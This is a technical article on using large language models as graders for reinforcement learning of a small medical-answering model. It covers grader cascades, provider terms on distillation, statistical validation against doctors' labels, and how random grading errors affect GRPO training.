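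They tested this on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead graders through style. The fast model alone chose the better answer in 68.0% of pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, which closed about 70% of the gap between the two models. Sending the same number at random raised it to 77.1%. The uncertain pairs took longer to judge, at 3,007 seconds against 2,615 for the random ones and 5,642 for the whole set, so the saving in time was smaller than the saving in calls.

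The benefit in training was much smaller. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model trained with the fast reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 28.5%. Xu and colleagues did not train a model on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts alone, so it isn't clear how much improvement was possible.

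A poor measure of uncertainty can waste the extra calls. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined picking the best of several answers to each of 500 prompts, with a budget for strong grades on a quarter of the prompts. Choosing the prompts for strong grading by how close the top scores were achieved only 5% of the gain from perfect selection. Asking the grader for a range around each score and choosing the prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26%. Grading each answer several times and using the spread of the scores achieved roughly the same. The paper describes random selection as a strong baseline.

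At the prices Liu and colleagues paid, the medical team could have GPT-4o-mini mark all 76,800 outputs for $12 and send a fifth of them to a grader as expensive as GPT-4o for another $44. That is about a quarter of the cost of using the expensive grader throughout. Two precautions would make the plan safer:

- **Regrade whole groups.** If a stricter grader marks only three of the eight outputs in a GRPO group, those three will look worse than the others even when they are just as good.
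- **Include some cases at random.** A confident mistake never triggers a second opinion. GPT-4o-mini's rating of 4.99 for the bone marrow answer means that it put almost all its probability on the top mark.

### Training a small grader from a large one

The team could also use a large model to grade a sample and train a smaller grader to reproduce its grades. Whitehouse and colleagues did this in mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 answers to each of a set of hard problems, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled each answer correct or incorrect. Balancing the two labels left 18,774 examples. The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B to reason about an answer and reach the same verdict. On a held-out set, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 70% to 81%.

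They then used different graders to train Qwen3-1.7B, without reference answers, and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics competitions:

| Grader | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B itself | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, not trained as a grader | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on GPT-OSS-120B's labels | 43.4% |

The trained grader produced a better model than the larger grader whose labels it had learned from. Much of the benefit seems to have come from which answers it practised on. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on answers by other models, it judged those answers more accurately, but the models it then trained did not improve. The grader also needs to be capable enough before training. The same training raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter grader by only 0.3 points, from 56.6%.

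In medicine, the large model's labels would contain more mistakes than labels made by checking mathematical answers, and the small grader would learn those mistakes. Training a grader would also save the team little money. Whitehouse and colleagues used 128 H200 chips to train theirs, whereas a provider could grade the team's whole run for a few hundred dollars or less. Training a grader makes more sense for a team that plans many runs or cannot send its data to a provider.

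### Whether providers allow it

The main commercial providers restrict customers from using their models to build competitors. The June 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use "Output" to develop AI models that compete with its products, apart from a "Permitted Exception". Google's terms for Gemini forbid using its services to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, forbid customers to access the services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". Anthropic's K12 terms, which apply to schools, contain the same clause.

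None of these clauses mentions scores, but they probably cover them. A score is output in the ordinary sense, because the model returns it, and a developer who trains on it is using it to develop a model. Anthropic's clause is broader, because it restricts access to the service for this purpose, whatever the service returns. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, captured in August 2026, records that OpenAI assigns all its rights in the output to the customer, but owning the scores does not remove a restriction on how the customer may use them.

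An older OpenAI contract, *Business terms* (2023), included an exception that let customers use output to develop models mainly intended to categorise, classify or organise data. It might have covered a small grader trained on a large one's verdicts, since a grader classifies answers, but probably not a chatbot trained on the same verdicts.

Much therefore depends on what counts as competing. A model that sorts a clinic's incoming messages is unlikely to compete with a general chatbot. It is less clear whether a model that answers patients' questions would, particularly since OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) list a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare. The team should describe its plan to the provider and get written permission before it starts.

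Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so a team can run the grader itself, and many of the licences are much more permissive than the terms for closed models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B use the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek's V3.1 uses the MIT licence. Neither licence restricts what users do with a model's output. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who uses the model's "outputs or results" to improve another model, and then distributes that model, to begin its name with "Llama". "Outputs or results" seems broad enough to include grades.

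A developer can change a model's licence between releases, so the team should read the licence for the version it downloads. If the team uses an open model through a hosting company, that company's terms also apply. GPT-OSS-120B is a strong candidate because it agreed with the panel almost as often as GPT-5 did and can run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

**Paid fine-tuning.** Some providers train one of their own models for a customer, using a grader the customer configures. OpenAI introduced such a service, reinforcement fine-tuning, in 2025. This conflicts less with the provider's terms because the customer isn't building a separate rival model, and the provider supplies the hardware. But the customer can't download the resulting model, and if the grader comes from the same provider, it is more likely to share the trained model's mistakes.

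### Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek

Anthropic treats grading as one of the uses it prohibits. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, some of which it said were rubric-based grading tasks that made Claude act as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers through request metadata. It did not publish the records behind these claims.

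Nathan Lambert, who worked on *Olmo 3*, expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he called 150,000 examples a very small number for training a language model. He thought a small team had probably been experimenting with rubrics. He considered it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek was using Claude in a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. Anthropic interpreted the same pattern as a way to increase throughput and avoid detection.

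The number of exchanges alone does not settle the disagreement. Lambert compares it with the training of a leading model, but 150,000 grades would be enough for almost two runs of the medical team's size, or more than twenty of the runs in *Judging the Judges*. DeepSeek could therefore have trained a small experimental model on Claude's grades, though Anthropic did not say how many of the exchanges involved grading.

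The case differs from the medical team's because Anthropic also alleged false accounts and breaches of its regional restrictions. Lambert added that providers' terms had long prohibited training competing models on their output, but no provider had acted against smaller developers. A provider can still start enforcing its terms at any time, and losing access halfway through a run would set a team back even without a lawsuit.

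### Private data and graders that change

Real patients' questions may contain names, dates and medical histories, and a hosted grader receives all of them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms* summarises a June 2025 version of the terms, which bars Anthropic from training its models on customers' content. That protection is useful, but it does not by itself prevent Anthropic from storing the data, and privacy law may require a specific contract for health information. OpenAI applies its healthcare addendum to patient data in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and a team using another service should check that an equivalent agreement covers that service. Under the same terms, OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and customers are responsible for following the law in any medical use.

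The team can reduce the risk by removing identifying details before it sends anything. This takes care, because an unusual illness and a small town may together identify someone. If the details matter to the answer, as a patient's age and medicines often do, running an open-weight grader on the team's own server is safer.

A hosted grader can also change or disappear during a project. Liu and colleagues depended on the probabilities that DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned to each rating. When the service stopped returning these probabilities, they had to use a newer DeepSeek model for additional runs. Providers accept little responsibility for such changes. Anthropic may suspend access without liability, according to ConductAtlas's summary, and OpenAI does not promise that its preview or beta services will remain available.

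If a provider offers dated versions of a model, the team should use one, because an undated name may start to point to a different model without warning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, used the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025 to grade its HealthBench answers. The team should also store a few hundred graded outputs and have the grader grade them again every week, because a shift in the grades means that the grader has changed.

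Before a new grader replaces the old one, it should grade the same stored outputs. If the old grader gives them an average of 0.62 and the new one 0.51, a drop of 0.11 in reward on the day of the switch would not be evidence that the trained model had changed. A difference that was equal for every output would not affect GRPO, but a new grader usually also ranks some outputs differently, so a doctor should look at the answers whose order changed most. With an open-weight grader, the team can avoid a forced switch by keeping its own copy of the parameters and the software that runs them.

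## Testing the grader on a small set of expert labels

Published error rates come from other questions, other rubrics and other models' outputs, so the medical team has to measure its own grader before training starts. A few hundred expert labels are enough if the team chooses the outputs carefully.

### The test procedure

The team could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 250 questions at random from the 20,000 and have the small model answer each one once, with the settings it will use in training.
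2. Add 50 of its outputs on rare or dangerous subjects, such as children's doses. Keep these separate so that they don't distort the overall error rates.
3. Have doctors mark every output as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the grader's verdict.
4. Have a second doctor independently label 50 of the random outputs.
5. Set aside 50 random outputs and 20 rare ones for development. Run the grader on them, read every disagreement with the doctors, and revise the grading instructions.
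6. Run the revised grader once on the other 230 outputs and calculate its error rates for each kind of case.

This takes 350 labels, or about 88 hours at 15 minutes each. The outputs have to come from the small model because a grader's error rates depend on the mistakes in the outputs it grades, and a stronger model would make fewer and subtler ones. Doctors label blind because people tend to approve grades they would not have given themselves, as the study of business cases found. The double labels show how closely two doctors agree, which limits how well any grader can do.

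The team cannot reuse the development outputs for the final test, because instructions adjusted to fit those 70 outputs will look better on them than on new ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that software for building graders rarely keeps development and test outputs separate. If the grader fails the final test and the team revises the instructions again, the team needs labels on new outputs for the retest.

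Some disagreements will turn out to be the doctor's mistake. The team should have a second doctor review the disagreements mixed with an equal number of agreements, without saying which are which. Reviewing the disagreements alone can only move the results in the grader's favour, because nobody looks for cases where the doctor and the grader made the same mistake.

### Why 90% agreement is not enough

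Suppose the final test on the 200 random outputs gives these results:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Experts reject | 12 | 108 | 120 |

The grader agrees with the experts on 180 of 200 outputs, or 90%. The experts accept 40% of outputs, so a grader that rejected everything would agree with them on 60%. This grader accepts 42%, so it would agree with the experts on 51.6% by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.79.

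Kappa exposes a grader that gives nearly everything the same verdict, but it also depends on how many outputs are good. If the experts accepted 95% of outputs and the grader made each kind of error just as often as before, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would fall to 0.43. Youden's J avoids this problem:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is 0.80 in both cases. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information.

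Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that even a grader with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's pass rate by up to ten percentage points, depending on whether it wrongly passes or wrongly fails more outputs. If it overstates one model's pass rate and understates another's, it can rank the two in the wrong order even when their true pass rates are almost 20 points apart.

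The problem appeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when Llama 3 70B's answers were used as the answer key. The key was right 79% of the time, but the resulting ranking of the top ten models was badly out of order. In another test, the key was right only 60% of the time, but its mistakes were random and the ranking was almost correct. The models are old, but the argument about agreement doesn't depend on which model does the grading.

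Researchers often report high agreement between the grader and experts, then treat the grader's scores as expert scores. Arawjo's simulations show that this can produce spurious findings. When the scores were numbers rather than yes-or-no verdicts, the risk was highest at levels of agreement that researchers usually call "almost perfect".

### Error rates and their margins

The grader accepted 12 of the 120 outputs that the experts rejected, so its false positive rate is 10%. It rejected 8 of the 80 that they accepted, so its false negative rate is also 10%. Both are estimates from small samples. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for x errors in n cases:

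centre = (x + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84)

margin = 1.96 ÷ (n + 3.84) × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)

For 12 errors in 120 cases, the centre is 11.2% and the margin is 5.4 points, so the interval runs from about 6% to 17%. For the false negative rate, it runs from about 5% to 19%. What matters for the false positive rate is the number of outputs the experts reject, not the total number of labels:

| Outputs rejected by experts | Grader accepts | False positive rate | 95% interval |
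|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 11% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| 120 | 12 | 10% | 6% to 17% |
| 480 | 48 | 10% | 8% to 13% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many labels. A grader that rejects all 30 bad outputs in a test set could still accept one bad output in ten in general.

The team should use the number of outputs, not the number of verdicts, as the sample size when calculating the confidence interval. Grading 200 outputs on seven criteria each produces 1,400 verdicts, but verdicts on the same output tend to be wrong together. Treating them as 1,400 independent cases would make the interval too narrow.

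An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 30 of the 120 rejected outputs concern doses, and the grader accepted 10 of those but only 2 of the other 90. Its false positive rate is then 33% on doses and 2% elsewhere. Even with so few cases, the intervals don't overlap (19% to 51% and 1% to 8%), so the team has good reason to check doses with a program or a doctor. Differences this large do occur. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities.

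### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the team now has the grader mark a new batch of 1,000 outputs, and it passes 58% of them. Some of those passes are mistakes, and some of the rejected outputs are good:

grader's pass rate = true pass rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true pass rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true pass rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

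corrected pass rate = (grader's pass rate − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

In this case it is (0.58 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 60%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the batch and the error rates. For the medical team, that interval is about 54% to 68%. Even grading an unlimited number of outputs would reduce the margin of error only from about seven points to six, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

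A margin of seven points is no better than the team would get by having doctors label 200 outputs from the new batch and ignoring the grader. But the correction lets the team reuse the old labels on later batches. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats direct labelling for the same number of labels, assuming unlimited grades. If the two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%. At 10%, the correction is better only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of seven recent graders met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the grader.

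### When the outputs change

The correction still works if the share of good outputs changes, but not if the grader's error rates do. Training can easily change those rates because it rewards whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. Suppose the false positive rate rises from 10% to 30% during training and the false negative rate stays at 10%. If the grader then passes 58% of outputs, the true pass rate is (0.58 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or about 47%, but a team still using the old rates would report 60%.

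A weak grader makes the problem worse because the correction divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch between the old error rates and the new ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail when one set of error rates is used for two models. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

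| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

With Mistral Large as the grader, the correction more than doubled the error, and its interval excluded zero, so the wrong answer looked certain. This happened because Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, a gap visible in the labels. The same problem could arise when comparing a small model before and after training, so the team should label outputs from both versions and compare the grader's J on each.

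However, similar values of J don't guarantee a safe comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could be due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 to 8.9 points.

Error rates can also shift without any training if the new batch contains more cases that the grader handles badly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates quality from the grader's error rates and offers a version that lets those rates vary between groups of outputs. The medical team could more simply correct the results for dose questions and other questions separately, then weight each by its share of the batch.

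### Prediction-powered inference

If the team can label some of the new outputs, it doesn't have to assume that the old error rates still apply. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced for scientific data, uses a small labelled sample to measure how far the grader is off on average, then adjusts its result for the whole batch:

estimate = grader's pass rate on unlabelled outputs + (experts' pass rate − grader's pass rate on labelled outputs)

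Suppose the batch contains 2,000 outputs and doctors label a random 200 of them. The doctors pass 61% of the 200 and the grader passes 59%, so the grader is two points too strict. If the grader passes 58% of the other 1,800, adding the two points gives an estimate of 60% for the doctors' pass rate. The same calculation works for scores between 0 and 1, with average scores in place of pass rates.

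The method works with a grader of any quality, but the labelled outputs must be a random sample of the batch. Using labels from the original test would make the estimate too low. The grader passed 42% of those outputs and the experts passed 40%, so the method would subtract 2 points and estimate 56%, although the true rate is 60%. The simpler correction works with those labels as long as the error rates haven't changed.

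*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with graders that all failed on the same roughly 8% of cases, and with deliberately biased graders. The method's statistical guarantee held in both tests because it came from the random choice of cases for people to label, so a worse grader only made the estimates less precise.

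With a very poor grader, the basic method can be less precise than the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight:

estimate = experts' pass rate + weight × (grader's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − grader's pass rate on labelled outputs)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight depends on how closely the grades track the labels and is about 0.71 in this example. The estimate is then 61% + 0.71 × (58% − 59%), or 60.3%.

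Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for comparing the methods. With 200 labels, 1,800 further grades, error rates of 10% and a true pass rate of 60%, they imply the following margins:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Corrected pass rate, with error rates from the same labels | ±5.9 points |
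| Prediction-powered inference, basic | ±4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±4.5 points |

The differences are larger with weak graders. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two answers Chatbot Arena users had preferred, with 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. In several cases, the nominal 90% intervals from the raw grades never contained the true win rate. The intervals for the corrected pass rate were 76 to 96 points wide, which is too wide to be useful. The tuned method's intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate almost as often as they should. GPT-5.2 was clearly the better grader for only one of the three pairs, so a newer grader would not necessarily have solved the problem.

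Tuned prediction-powered inference is the better choice for the medical team whenever doctors can label part of the batch. The corrected pass rate is suitable for quick estimates between rounds of labelling, as long as the model has changed little.

### How many labels a grader can save

The subtitle of Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's paper is "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". The theorem behind it concerns one task, estimating the share of a model's outputs that experts would accept. It assumes that:

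- experts and the grader each give every output a yes-or-no verdict;
- experts label a random sample, and the grader marks both that sample and a separate random sample without labels;
- the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the grader's error rates are;
- the grader's agreement with the experts is at least 50%, but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that the experts accept.

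Under these conditions, no method of using the grader can do better than doubling the number of expert labels. For example, 100 expert labels plus any number of grades are worth at most 200 expert labels alone.

The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method beats tuned prediction-powered inference, which multiplies the value of each label by at most

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

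where r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. They then show that r² cannot exceed 0.5 when agreement is no higher than the model's pass rate. High agreement doesn't help by itself. If experts accept 95% of outputs and a grader accepts 95% at random, the two agree 90.5% of the time, but r is zero and the grader saves no labels.

The last condition compares the grader's agreement with the experts to the small model's pass rate, both of which the team can measure. It doesn't depend on which model is larger or does better on benchmarks. In the example, agreement is 90% and the pass rate is 60%, so the limit of two does not apply.

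Dorner and colleagues also prove a looser limit for stronger graders. If the model passes at least half the time and the grader's agreement is at least 50%, let ε be the grader's rate of disagreement divided by the model's failure rate. When ε is 1 or less, the multiplier is at most 2 ÷ ε. A grader that errs on 10% of outputs from a model that fails on 40% has an ε of 0.25, so the limit is eight. The actual benefit is much smaller:

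| Experts accept | Limit on the multiplier | Best multiplier with 10% error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.6 |

A stronger grader can therefore save more than half the labels, but the saving shrinks as the small model improves, even if the grader doesn't get worse. In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the multiplier with yes-or-no verdicts exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The multiplier stayed below two when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B. Newer graders could do better on the same outputs, but the theorem would still apply.

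The multiplier can be higher if the grader gives a probability instead of a verdict, though prediction-powered inference has a similar limit of two when the grader is no better than the model. The theorem does not limit how many grades training can use, so a grader that saves few labels in measuring the pass rate might still supply a useful reward for every output.

Kim uses the same relationship to plan how many expert labels an evaluation needs. Suppose a team wants the precision of 200 expert labels and r² is 0.7. With 2,000 grades it needs 65 labels, and with 400 grades, 100 labels are more than enough. It always needs at least 60 labels, or 200 × (1 − 0.7), however many grades it has. The team has to estimate r² from a pilot, and the 200 test outputs can serve as one.

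As a rough guide, Arawjo considers a grader worth using for this purpose if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor if r² is below 0.2. Arawjo's software does not calculate results from fewer than 15 labels. In the medical team's example, r² is about 0.63, but it would fall to 0.39 if the small model's pass rate reached 90%.

Labelling more of the cases where the grader predicts experts' judgments poorly saves a little more. Kim found savings of up to 12.9% when r² was 0.8 for one kind of case and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. For the medical team, the danger of dosing mistakes is a better reason to label extra dose questions.

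### Reporting the result

Many published evaluations leave out the information needed to judge them. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks reported any statistics. Fiedler recommends reporting whether and how a result was corrected, where the labels came from, both error rates, J, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. A comparison of two models should also report the difference in J between them.

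The medical team might write that its grader passed 58% of 1,000 outputs, that the corrected rate is 60% with a 95% interval of 54% to 68%, and that both error rates were 10% on 200 labelled outputs from the untrained model. Readers can then see that the correction may be out of date, because the labelled outputs came from the model before training. If J is low or has changed, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable number.

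## What random grading errors do to training

A grader with error rates of 10% will misjudge more than 7,000 of the medical team's 76,800 outputs. How much these mistakes harm training depends largely on whether they are related to what the model writes. If they are random, training can still work despite a surprising number of them.

### Why learning depends on J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO when the grader simply accepts or rejects each output. The result depends on J, the same measure that the team uses to test its grader. J is 1 minus the two error rates, which is the same as

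J = true positive rate − false positive rate

where the true positive rate is the share of good outputs that the grader accepts. The argument has four steps:

1. An output earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore the true positive rate for good outputs and the false positive rate for bad ones. The difference between these averages is J.
2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward. This lowers both averages by the same amount, so the difference is still J.
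3. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the grader accepts a share q of all outputs, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which gives

   average advantage of good outputs − average advantage of bad outputs = J ÷ √(q(1 − q))

4. The update makes outputs with higher advantages more likely. A standard deviation is never negative, so the sign of J alone decides whether good or bad outputs gain.

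Suppose 40% of the small model's answers to a question are good, and the grader accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The difference between these rates, J, is 0.8. The grader accepts 42% of all answers, so the standard deviation of its grades is 0.49. Good answers get an average advantage of +0.97 and bad ones −0.65, a gap of 1.62. With a perfect grader, the gap would be 2.04, so the errors shrink it by about a fifth without changing its sign.

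If J is zero, the grader accepts good and bad answers equally often. Individual updates still move the model, but in no consistent direction. If J is negative, bad answers score higher on average and training makes the model worse. *Olmo 3* does not divide by the standard deviation, so the gap is J and the same three outcomes follow.

The speed of learning also depends on how often the model already succeeds. In the simplest version of the theory, if g is the share of good outputs,

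change in g per step ≈ learning rate × (g(1 − g))² × J ÷ √(q(1 − q))

With a perfect grader, the model learns fastest from questions it gets right about half the time, and almost five times more slowly from those it gets right 90% of the time. Random errors slow training, so at a J of 0.5 it needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. The relationship isn't exact, because errors also change the standard deviation.

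Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, errors change how quickly the model improves but not where it ends up. This conclusion requires several assumptions:

- Every output is either good or bad, and the chance of a grading error depends only on which it is.
- The model already produces a good output occasionally, since training cannot reinforce something that never appears.
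- Groups are large, updates are small, and the outputs come from the current version of the model.
- Nothing else holds the model back. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J makes it settle at a lower level. More steps cannot close that gap.

### Testing the theory on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems because automatic tests show which solutions are correct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems, with eight outputs per problem and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They flipped test results at random to set the error rates, and did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting. The table shows how often the trained model solved held-out problems on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of them.

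| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The effect of training clearly changes direction at zero. Training with a grader only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed almost all of the model's ability, but the model still learned something from a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs.

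The evidence is weaker for "rate, not fate", the claim that random grading errors slow learning but don't limit how good the model eventually gets. At a J of 0.7, the model made 73% of the gain it made with perfect grading. Either slower learning or a permanent limit could explain the shortfall, and the runs were too short to tell which. The distinction hardly matters to a team whose fixed budget will run out before the model can catch up, because the team ends up with a weaker model either way.

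At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula suggests that this happened because most of the model's early programs were wrong. Accepting 70% of the wrong programs gave rewards a standard deviation of 0.44, while rejecting 70% of the few correct ones gave only 0.19. Dividing J by these figures gives a gap of 0.68 with false positives and 1.56 with false negatives. False negatives would do more harm if the model were usually right. This explanation is only rough, because a grader that rejects so many correct programs would often reward none in a group of eight. Rad and colleagues connect the result to their predictions for late training, but they predict that false negatives do more harm at that stage.

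### Converting published error shares into J

Published error figures often need converting before they can go into the formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports candidate graders' errors as shares of all verdicts, so subtracting GPT-4o-mini's science figures (19.8% wrongly accepted and 4.4% wrongly rejected) from 1 would give a J that is too high, at 0.76.

The conversion requires the share of criteria that the outputs truly met. Suppose it is 30%, so that 70% are unmet:

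false positive rate = 19.8 ÷ 70 = 28%

false negative rate = 4.4 ÷ 30 = 15%

J = 1 − 0.28 − 0.15 = 0.57

The 30% is an assumption, but a plausible one because the untrained model met 27.6% of the criteria that reward including something. The two error rates are sensitive to it. If the true share were 50%, the false positive rate would be 40% and the false negative rate 9%. J changes much less, staying between 0.52 and 0.57 for any share from 20% to 50%.

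On the same 30% assumption, the other graders compare as follows:

| Grader | J, medicine | J, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.51 |

GPT-5-mini matches GPT-5 on J, although it agreed with the reference panel less often. This is because it missed very few met criteria, and J counts each error rate equally. Even Qwen3-30B-A3B, the least accurate candidate, has a J well above zero. If its errors were random, a model could learn from its grades, though slowly.

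A rubric reward is a weighted sum of verdicts rather than a single yes or no, but J has much the same role. If the error rates are the same for every criterion and all the weights are positive, then

average graded score = false positive rate + J × true score

Suppose two science answers deserve scores of 0.5 and 0.3. GPT-4o-mini would give them about 0.57 and 0.45 on average. The better answer still scores higher on average, but the difference shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.11. Random errors can then easily put two similar answers in the wrong order within any one group.

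### Errors that fall on one output or a whole group

Two graders with the same error rates can affect training differently, depending on whether their mistakes affect single outputs or all the outputs for a question. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four patterns of error on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, much like a rubric with three equal criteria. They trained on 374 exercises with 16 outputs per group, flipped 10% of results at random, and used the correct tests to measure progress on 90 other exercises. The table gives each setting's best score.

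| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all outputs in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all outputs in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one output | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one output | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected a whole group did less harm than errors that affected single outputs, although several of these settings had only one or two runs. Ties may explain part of the difference. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. Flipping every grade gives them all a zero, so they still tie and the model learns nothing from them. Flipping only one grade gives that program an advantage of about −3.9, so the update strongly discourages a correct program.

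When the programs differ in quality, flipping the whole group reverses the lesson exactly. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, so the best program looks worst and every advantage changes sign. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p) × original − p × original = (1 − 2p) × original

Suppose the model trains on the same group ten times and the results flip twice. An output with an advantage of +2 gets +2 eight times and −2 twice, which averages +1.2, or 60% of the original. A flip rate of p scales an output's advantage by 1 − 2p on average, so the average keeps the correct sign as long as p is below 50%. For a grader whose two error rates both equal p, J is also 1 − 2p.

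Plesner and colleagues repeated the whole-group test with Qwen3 8B at several flip rates. Each score below is the average of two checks late in training.

| Groups flipped | Expected signal left | Score | Difference in points (95% interval) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 | – | 4 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) | 6 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) | 4 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) | 4 |
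| 40% | 20% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) | 4 |

At a flip rate of 50%, the average fell to 0.355 and the runs varied greatly. The losses up to 30% look small, but the intervals include losses of up to about three points at 20% and four at 30%. The intervals also cover only variation between training runs, not variation between sets of exercises. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, with one run for each setting, there was no loss at a flip rate of 30% (0.603, against 0.600 without errors).

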